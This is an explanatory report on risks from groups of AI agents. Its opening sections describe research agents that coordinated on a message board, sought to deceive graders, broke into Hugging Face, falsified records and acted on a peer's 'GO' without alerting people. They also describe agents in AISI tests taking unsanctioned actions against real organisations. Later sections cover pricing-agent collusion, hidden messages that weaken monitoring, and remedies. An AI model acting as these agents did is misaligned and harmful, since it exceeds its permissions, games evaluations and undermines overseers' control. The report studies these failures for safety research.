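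The group was far from perfectly coordinated, with agents overwriting each other's work and ignoring requests to pause. But they were generous with one another. METR saw little trading of favours and no sign of agents leaving the work to others. Copies of a model are not always this generous. In an earlier experiment, copies of OpenAI's o3 withheld information that they could have shared at no loss to themselves.

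Some agents sacrificed their own chances to help the group learn how the exercises were graded, since certain tests could ruin the exercise of the agent that ran them. Other agents recruited volunteers that were near the end of their budgets and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent wanted to delay but gave in after receiving a message that its sacrifice would save hundreds. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own results, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

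Agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version made no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a grader that didn't exist. The board helped to spread the belief. The failure was correlated because the agents shared both a model and a source of information.

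### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The attack grew out of this search for information, as agents hoped that private data on Hugging Face would contain clues about the grader. On 11 July one agent found a way in and others confirmed it. Hundreds then stopped what they were doing and joined. About 700 took part, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Most of the leading agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

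METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| :- | :- |
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to exercises, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access or passwords that the group could use | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
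| Restarting the software that the exercise was about | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, but then a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, the first of these two agents treated the message as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no authority to give it.

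A few agents refused to take part, and agents sometimes restrained one another. When one proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first complied. But no agent alerted a person, and METR's search found only three to six that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

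METR describes the limits of these findings at length. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. That model had taken part in the attack, and its summaries tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they described. The investigators had little time to check the counts of reasons. About 7% of the agents' records contained entries the agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI invited the investigators, chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details, though METR says its text marks any important removals. METR took no payment beyond about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models.

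OpenAI had also switched off several safeguards that protect its public products. In later tests, the same kind of model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. The incident is therefore good evidence of what a large group of unsupervised agents can do, but a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do it.

### Separate runs that found each other in Britain

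About two weeks later, a different company's model did something similar. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

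One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI had meant the runs to be independent, so an evaluator could have overestimated the later agents' ability by crediting them with the earlier agent's progress.

The scale was tiny compared with the July group, and one agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, so the one-in-five figure shouldn't be read as a stable rate. The case matters mainly because the model came from Anthropic. If only OpenAI's agents had done this, the obvious explanation would be the way OpenAI trains them. OpenAI believes that its agents' behaviour began as a side effect of training them to work in teams. Anderson thinks that Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, in which case team training could explain both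 cases. He would be more worried if the models had learned to seek out allies simply because it helps them succeed.

In these exercises, errors in AISI's instructions sometimes led agents to conclude wrongly that they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed, so tasks that seemed impossible are only part of the cause. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

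### Did the group make its members worse?

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks the July group made its members' failings worse. Agents cited their peers as a reason to continue, and by sharing discoveries they did things that most could not have done alone. He allows that contact with the others may have made each agent less scrupulous, or that the group as a whole may have behaved worse than its members would have separately.

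The rival explanation is that agents already inclined to cheat found one another. Anderson acknowledges that an agent was unlikely to come across the board unless it was already looking for a way around its task. OpenAI's figures strongly support him on this point, because the agents on the board were almost all stuck. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed there. Even if agents discussed all 198, they discussed at most about 15 of the 700 that a model had solved before.

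The research model had also learned to misbehave before July. OpenAI found that searches for hidden files and grading code, and unauthorised messages between agents, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. In AISI's tests, one agent was mainly responsible for the most serious act, an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, so a capable agent can behave badly without a large group.

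But a tendency to cheat doesn't explain why the agents went from looking for loopholes in a test to breaking into another company. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face before one of them showed that it could work. Within hours, over 90% were.

The news that a method worked could have had this effect both by informing agents that were already willing and by persuading others that the attack was acceptable. The table of reasons better supports the first explanation, since nearly all the agents wanted to learn about the grader and only a fifth mentioned helping others. The agent that changed its mind after reading "GO" is a clear case of persuasion, because the message contained nothing new about the task. The volunteers are harder to classify, because sacrificing one's own result to help others is not ordinary cheating, but agents that thought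 they had already failed had little to lose.

Most likely, being stuck determined which agents joined the board, and the group influenced what they did there. Nobody has measured how large that influence was. OpenAI could measure it by restarting copies of an agent from the moment before it first read the board. Some copies would see the messages, some would get the same technical information with no sign of other agents, and some would get neither. If the first two sets behaved alike, the group mattered mainly as a source of information. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the related question of how the agents would have behaved in other circumstances.

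Anderson also expects groups like this to become more ambitious than the agents that form them. He reasons that agents with large goals need allies more, that ambitious ideas give their holders more reason to spread them, and that the groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be the persistent ones. The evidence so far is thin. Anderson acknowledges that the July group never pursued anything grander than passing its test. The group did grow back after OpenAI rebuilt the system that held an earlier board, which Anderson counts as support for his argument about survival. His understanding is that OpenAI had not detected the board.

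An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a security alert on 27 June to agents using a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI says the people who handled the outage in early July didn't know how much the messages mattered. METR found that agents rarely tried to hide from people. The group returned because those who had seen the signs didn't act on them, so it is unclear how it would have done against people trying to stop it.

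## Which research problems experts put first, and what has been tried on them

OpenAI could rerun its own agents to find out how much the July group influenced its members. Most researchers have less money and less access to models, so they have to choose their questions carefully. Several expert groups have ranked or listed the open problems to help them. The experts agree that groups of agents need testing, but they give much less attention to helping agents with different principals reach fair agreements.

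### How one survey ranked the problems

The most detailed ranking is in *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25, and ranked the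 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 7 | Measuring and testing groups of agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| 11 | Safety and new abilities that emerge when agents interact | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 |
| 16 | Transparency, unequal information and communication | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
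| 17 | Detecting and preventing collusion | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 |
| 18 | Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 |
| 56 | Incentives for agents to cooperate | 3.00 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| 57 | Collaboration between people and AI | 3.20 | 3.50 | 11.20 |
| 64 | Mechanism design and communication among agents | 2.80 | 3.50 | 9.80 |

The first six rows are the survey's multi-agent interactions category, and the last three are its cooperative AI category. Mechanism design means writing rules that lead self-interested players to a good result. The two categories differ by about 0.4 points in tractability but by 1.4 in importance. Respondents apparently thought that studying what goes wrong between agents would prevent severe harm, but that studying how to make cooperation work mostly wouldn't.

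The definition of importance may explain part of this gap. Few people would picture a disaster when buyers pay slightly too much every day or agents often fail to close a good deal. But a rule that makes cooperation worthwhile can also prevent conflict, so the low scores for cooperative AI are hard to reconcile with the high scores for the failures it is meant to prevent.

Between four and seven people rated each of these areas, so the exact ranks are fragile. If one of the seven who rated the importance of testing groups had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have fallen from 7th to 14th. Respondents also chose which categories to rate, so many were probably judging their own field. That can't fully explain the ranks, because the people who rated cooperative AI presumably worked on it too, and they scored it low.

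### What the other lists add

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting that Singapore's government organised in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes. They didn't rank the problems, but they named three as the most urgent priorities: the growing misuse of AI, the safety of models that anyone can download, and models that resist oversight.

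Problems involving groups of agents appear further down the list. For agents in the economy, the contributors want adversarial tests of several agents working together, and ways to identify agents so that people can trace their actions. They also want monitoring of groups of agents to catch coordinated cyberattacks. A companion report includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles for managing agents, but describes practice in this area as less mature than for some of the other principles.

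Hammond and colleagues group their recommendations under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration with other fields. They call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments, secure protocols for interactions between agents, and research on who is legally liable when no single system caused the harm. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues begin with who has the power to fix each problem. They find gaps in multi-agent testing and in standards for identifying agents, and warn that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last.

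All four lists include testing groups of agents. The survey doesn't rank identity or liability, partly because it left out governance and policy, and partly because too few respondents rated its four areas on accountability. Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, so they don't directly analyse deals between consumers' own agents, such as those in Anthropic's office marketplace.

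The Singapore Consensus states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents without further research, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The July attack partly fits this description, since OpenAI's staff had seen agents using message boards weeks earlier.

### Testing groups and predicting what they will do

Nobody can test every possible group of agents. With ten models to choose from, there are 2,002 possible groups of five agents and about 10 million groups of twenty, even if the instructions never vary. Each group may also need many runs. If a group fails once in 1,000 runs on average, researchers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

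Researchers have tried to predict what a large group of agents would do from measurements of individual agents. This worked for Flint and colleagues' naming game and for De Marzo and colleagues' study of conformity, but in both an agent only had to choose between two options. Agents that negotiate or write software have far more choices, so similar methods may not work for them.

The available comparisons suggest that simulations are poor predictors of how agents perform once deployed. Agents earn large profits in the simulated vending business, but Andon Labs' real shop and café lost money. This isn't a fair test of the simulation, because a simulated vending machine is a poor model of a café. OpenAI's later tests are more informative because they showed that the kind of model behind the July attack behaved far better when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

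Prediction is even harder when models can tell that they are being tested. The Singapore Consensus lists this ability as one reason to develop new kinds of evaluation. A group may also be harder to fool than a single agent, since one member that notices the test could tell the others.

Accurate forecasts made in advance would be convincing evidence that a simulation can predict a real market. A company planning to open a marketplace for agents could simulate it, publish a range for the share of deals it expects to go wrong, and then open the market to a small number of real customers. If the real share fell within the forecast range in several such trials, regulators would have a reason to trust the next simulation. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, recommend a similar sequence of simulation, limited pilot and full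 release, though as a safeguard rather than a test of the simulation.

### Telling collusion from a high price

Experiments that forced price cuts showed that Q-learning programs had learned to punish undercutting. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of language models inferred punishment from less direct evidence. Some looked for a link between a seller's price and its rival's previous price, and others relied on what the agents wrote about their plans.

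If the cost of a product rises gradually, two sellers that ignore each other will both raise their prices and seem to be following each other. To rule out a shared cause like this, researchers have to change one seller's price themselves. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* examines what agents learn through reinforcement learning in a standard pricing game and in the Kyle market, a model of trading on private information. Economists can calculate the competitive outcome in both, so they can distinguish an agent that plays badly from one that holds to a cartel.

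Unlike a human manager, a seller's software agent can be copied. An auditor could show the copy a price cut that never happened and see whether it starts a price war. Idowu and colleagues list this kind of replay among their audit methods. The test works only if the copy has the same memory as the original and can't tell that the price cut is fake, and it requires the seller to hand over its agent.

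Idowu and colleagues consider one problem fundamental even with a good test. Agents with the same training may make the same choices without coordinating, so strict monitoring could punish them just for being similar. Agents might also hide messages to each other in ordinary text, which would make monitoring their conversations less reliable.

### Published rules and fines in a simulated market

The fullest test of a remedy is *Institutional AI*, a set of experiments from January 2026 that compared a written ban on collusion with rules that a program enforced. The experiments used a market with two firms and two products, modelled on the 2024 experiment in which language models learned to specialise. Each firm chooses how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises.

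The prices and costs in the 2024 experiment give firms a reason to divide such a market. A product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm.

| | Each firm's output of its cheaper product | Its output of the other product | Price | Each firm's profit per round |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
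| Firms compete | 47 | 27 | 63 | 1,444 |
| Firms divide the market | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |

Dividing the market is worth about 356 a round to each firm, at the expense of customers who pay 70 instead of 63. A penalty removes the temptation if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that a firm is caught, S is what it then loses, and Δπ is the gain from colluding, here 356.

In the version of the experiment with enforcement, a simple program checked how concentrated each market was and how far each firm had specialised. When these measures crossed fixed thresholds, a second program issued a warning, then fines, and finally a temporary suspension. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%. With the numbers above, a 35% fine costs 630, so it deters only firms that expect to pay it in at least 56% of rounds. For a 75% fine, that threshold falls to about 26%. Firms could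 also earn credits for good behaviour and return to good standing.

The researchers ran 90 markets under each regime, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs.

| | No rules | Written ban in the instructions | Enforced rules |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Severe market division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Strong or severe division | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average score, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

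The written ban made little difference. With the ban, there were five fewer severe cases in 90, which could easily be chance, and the average score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The agents seem to have adjusted after they were caught. The threat of sanctions did not deter them from the start, since 81 of the 90 markets had at least one sanction and the average market had nearly five fines.

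Much of the improvement may reflect how the researchers measured it. They scored the outcome on concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the enforcement program monitored. The agents also received a notice each round describing what the program was monitoring. Firms that learned to stay under the thresholds would score well whether or not customers benefited.

Dividing a market also doesn't always raise prices. In the 2024 experiment, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms did this, the price would be about 57, lower than the 63 that competition produces, but the market would still score as severely divided. A test of such rules should therefore count what customers pay, and preferably use a different measure from the one the enforcer watches.

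The market also had only two firms and was fully visible, with output figures that nobody could falsify. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite gaming, and they want to test markets with more firms and direct communication. The companion paper to *Institutional AI* argues that regulators could inspect published rules of this kind without access to the companies' agents, which would remove one obstacle to using them in a real market.

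*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests other interventions, including one based on the economist Joseph Harrington's model of a cartel that must take into account paying damages if the authorities act. This research would be most useful if it compared several penalties in the same market, measuring how close each brings prices to the competitive level and how often it punishes firms that did nothing wrong. The second measure matters because fining every firm in every round would eliminate collusion but ruin the market.

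### Borrowing from the fight against human cartels

Competition authorities have long dealt with human cartels. Idowu and colleagues sort the authorities' methods into five kinds and propose a version of each for AI agents.

| Method used against people | Version for agents | Main difficulty |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Fines and exclusion | Lower scores, fewer tools, removal from the market | Working out which agent caused the result |
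| Leniency for the first to confess | Protection for an agent that breaks ranks | False reports, and agents that don't know they are colluding |
| Monitoring and audits | Logs of messages, prices and memory, with random checks | Separating coordination from similar reasoning |
| Market design | Sealed offers, delayed price data, changing partners | The same limits hinder useful cooperation |
| Oversight | Separate teams for training agents and policing them, and a way to shut the system down | Too many decisions for people to review |

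The evidence for these methods is uneven. Chica and colleagues (2024) added a penalty for above-average prices to Q-learning programs, the simple learners used in the early pricing experiments, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. A programmer can build such a penalty into what a Q-learning program learns, but a shop that rents a language model usually can't do the same to the model, so it has to rely on instructions or outside sanctions.

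Banerjee (2023) proposes adapting cartel leniency to pricing programs. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel first. Under Banerjee's proposal, a platform promises to top up the income of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate with cuts of their own.

In the earlier pricing example, two sellers each charge 17 and earn 196 a round. A seller that drops to 15 earns 240 for one round, but then faces a price war in which it earns perhaps 160 a round. If the platform guarantees that seller at least 196 a round during the price war, the seller loses nothing by cutting its price. Its rival can work this out too, so both rush to cut first. In theory, prices fall at once and the platform never pays anything.

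A rival that cuts its price to compete looks much like one that cuts its price to punish, so the platform might pay rewards for ordinary competition. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents could take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. A trial would need to include agents that try to cheat the scheme, since they are harder to handle than agents that simply want to confess.

Some market designs would be cheaper to try. Sealed offers make a cartel harder to hold together because a member can undercut the others without being detected immediately. The European Commission used a related remedy on container shipping companies in 2016, when it had them stop announcing price rises they had not committed to. A marketplace for AI agents could hide sellers' current prices from their rivals and publish averages a week later. But this would be difficult to enforce in an open shop,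 because shoppers' agents need current prices and any seller can pose as a shopper.

Idowu and colleagues also advise mixing models, because copies of one model may settle on the same high price. They cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which more sellers and more varied models reduced collusion. In *Institutional AI*, however, mixed pairs divided the market about as much as matching pairs, with average scores of 3.2 and 3.0 without rules. Mixing models may help only when there are more than two sellers, or it may reduce price collusion but not specialisation. An experiment that varied the number of sellers and the mix of models separately could settle the question.

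### Training agents to cooperate without colluding

Developers could also try to change the agents themselves. The trade-off that Anderson describes makes this difficult, because training agents to defer to one another can do harm, and so can training them to resist exploitation.

A deeper difficulty is that the players' payoffs don't reflect how cooperation affects everyone else. In the first section's examples, two agents that share a web service both do better if they limit their requests, and two sellers both do better if they limit their price cuts. The players face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma in each case, so an agent that learns only from their payoffs will learn to cooperate in both. But the agents' restraint keeps the web service fast for its other users, while the sellers' restraint costs their customers 500.

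Rules that help AI agents cooperate can also help them collude. Enforceable contracts supported cooperation best in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, but sellers could use the same contracts to fix prices.

Developers have few published results to guide them, apart from those for Claude Opus 4.8, which showed better conduct but weaker defences. *Institutional AI* suggests training agents on the record of warnings, fines and recoveries from a policed market. An agent trained this way might learn why its conduct was harmful, or only what the detector misses. Idowu and colleagues consider adaptation to the detector a general danger of monitoring.

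A better test would use pairs of situations with identical payoffs for the agents but opposite effects on outsiders. For example, two agents could agree to stop flooding a server in one situation and to keep a price high in the other. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time over the server but 10% over the price has learned when to cooperate, unlike one that cooperates 90% of the time in both. Testers could add a partner that breaks its promises, to check that the agent can protect itself without bullying others.

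Such a test would still be simpler than real trade, where an agent may not know whom a deal affects. Two suppliers who agree on a common plug may be helping their customers or shutting out a third supplier. A principal may also want a cartel, and an obedient agent would help form it. Developers would have to decide in advance which agreements their models should refuse to make, no matter who asks.

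### Dividing roles and information

A company that can't retrain a model can still decide what each agent does and sees, but the remedies for collusion are the opposite of those for poor teamwork.

To make collusion harder, Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents only partly overlapping views of a situation, restricting messages to what the task requires, and rotating which agents work together. An agent that can't see what the others are doing can't easily check that they are keeping to a secret agreement. Rotation also helps when reviewers approve a colleague's work because they will need approval themselves, since a reviewer that will never meet that colleague again has less to fear from rejecting its work.

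But in the team experiments, agents with partial views overlooked ethical problems and lost track of important facts. A company that splits up information to stop its agents from conspiring may therefore get a team that harms customers without conspiring.

One solution is to give the worker agents narrow views and let a separate checker see the whole record. The checker should answer to different people from those who want the work finished. Idowu and colleagues likewise say that a team tuning agents for performance shouldn't also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. For his simulated service company, Krishnan proposes a modest version of the same idea, an agent whose only duty is to keep the shared record accurate.

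Researchers could test this by giving the same job to four kinds of team, varying whether workers see all of the job or only part of it, and whether there is an independent checker. The job would need to include chances both to collude and to overlook harm, because a design can do well on one and badly on the other. Shen and colleagues found that varying the size and hierarchy of their consultancies had little effect, so it may be more useful to study who sees which information.

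### Identity and records

Sanctions depend on knowing whom to punish. A person who loses a licence can't easily take on a new identity, but an operator can copy a sanctioned agent, alter it slightly and give it a new name. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer who responds to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters changed. There is no agreement on how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one.

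Reputation also works less well when new identities are cheap. Suppose an agent can gain 1,000 by cheating once, and a new account costs 10. If it's caught, it loses no more than the money and time needed to build a new reputation. On Moltbook, owners registered dozens of agents each on average, which shows how quickly accounts can multiply. Linking each agent to a legal owner is more promising than trying to define the agent itself, because a penalty on the owner still applies if the agent's model or name changes.

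Owners may have good reasons to keep their link to an agent private, since suppliers could learn a lot from a public list of a company's purchasing agents. A marketplace could hold the owner's identity and reveal it only after a serious complaint. On the open internet, where no single marketplace holds this information, several bodies would have to recognise one another's records.

Records of what agents did are just as necessary. Idowu and colleagues want systems to log messages between agents, their actions, and everything they write to memory. METR's difficulties with the records of the July attack suggest that systems should also store logs where the agents can't edit them, and that investigators need a way to search the logs without relying on a model involved in the incident.

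A company could test whether its records are good enough by staging a harmless incident and giving investigators only the logs. The investigators should be able to identify the agents involved, their owners, and the message or decision that started the incident. If they can't, they are unlikely to manage it for a real incident that crosses several companies.

### Who answers when agents fix prices

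The hardest legal case is when agents raise prices together without a person asking them to. Competition law mainly targets agreements between people or companies, and *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* notes that the law may not cover tacit collusion between agents. A company that just watches and matches a rival's price usually commits no offence, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

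Who can address the problem depends on where the agents interact. Reid and colleagues sort these settings into three tiers by the minimum amount of shared governance.

| Tier | Example | Who can act |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Singular governance | One company's agents process its insurance claims | The company, which controls every agent |
| Federated governance | Several companies' agents trade on a platform with agreed rules | The platform and its members together |
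| Open environments | Agents meet strangers on the open internet | No single body; public infrastructure and collective action |

In the first tier, a company whose agents collude, for example by approving each other's faulty work, usually bears much of the loss and can redesign the system. In the second, the platform sees every seller's prices and can enforce rules like those in *Institutional AI*, but its incentives may not match the buyers'. If it takes a 10% commission and 100 customers each buy one unit whatever the price, raising the price from 10 to 15 increases its earnings from 100 to 150. The platform has more reason to stop collusion where high prices drive many customers away. In the third tier, buyers depend on public authorities that may not see the prices or know whose agents set them.

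The business using the agent, the model's developer or the platform could be liable for price-fixing that nobody requested. The business wrote the agent's instructions and received the extra profit. But a small shop can't predict what a rented model will do, and Idowu and colleagues worry about penalising companies for behaviour they never programmed. The developer trained the model and can change it for every customer at once, but may know nothing about the market or the instructions. The platform is well placed to notice a pattern, but it didn't set the prices.

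The German petrol stations show why blame is hard to divide. Margins rose only when both rivals adopted pricing software, so each owner could truthfully say that adopting it would have done no harm if the other had kept setting prices by hand.

Regulators could avoid the question of blame by making businesses return the extra profit whether or not anyone intended it. This requires knowing the competitive price, which researchers can calculate in a simulation but regulators can only estimate, as economists had to do for American rents. A regulator whose estimate was too low would take money from sellers who had competed fairly.

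Duties set out clearly in advance may be easier to enforce. A law could require a business to keep its agent's messages, to test before use how the agent responds to a rival's price cut, and to stop it from discussing prices with competitors. A business that had done all this would face a lighter penalty if collusion happened anyway. Tacit collusion between strangers' agents may involve no messages, so only the price-cut test would help against it, and the test's value depends on whether it predicts what the agent does in a real market.
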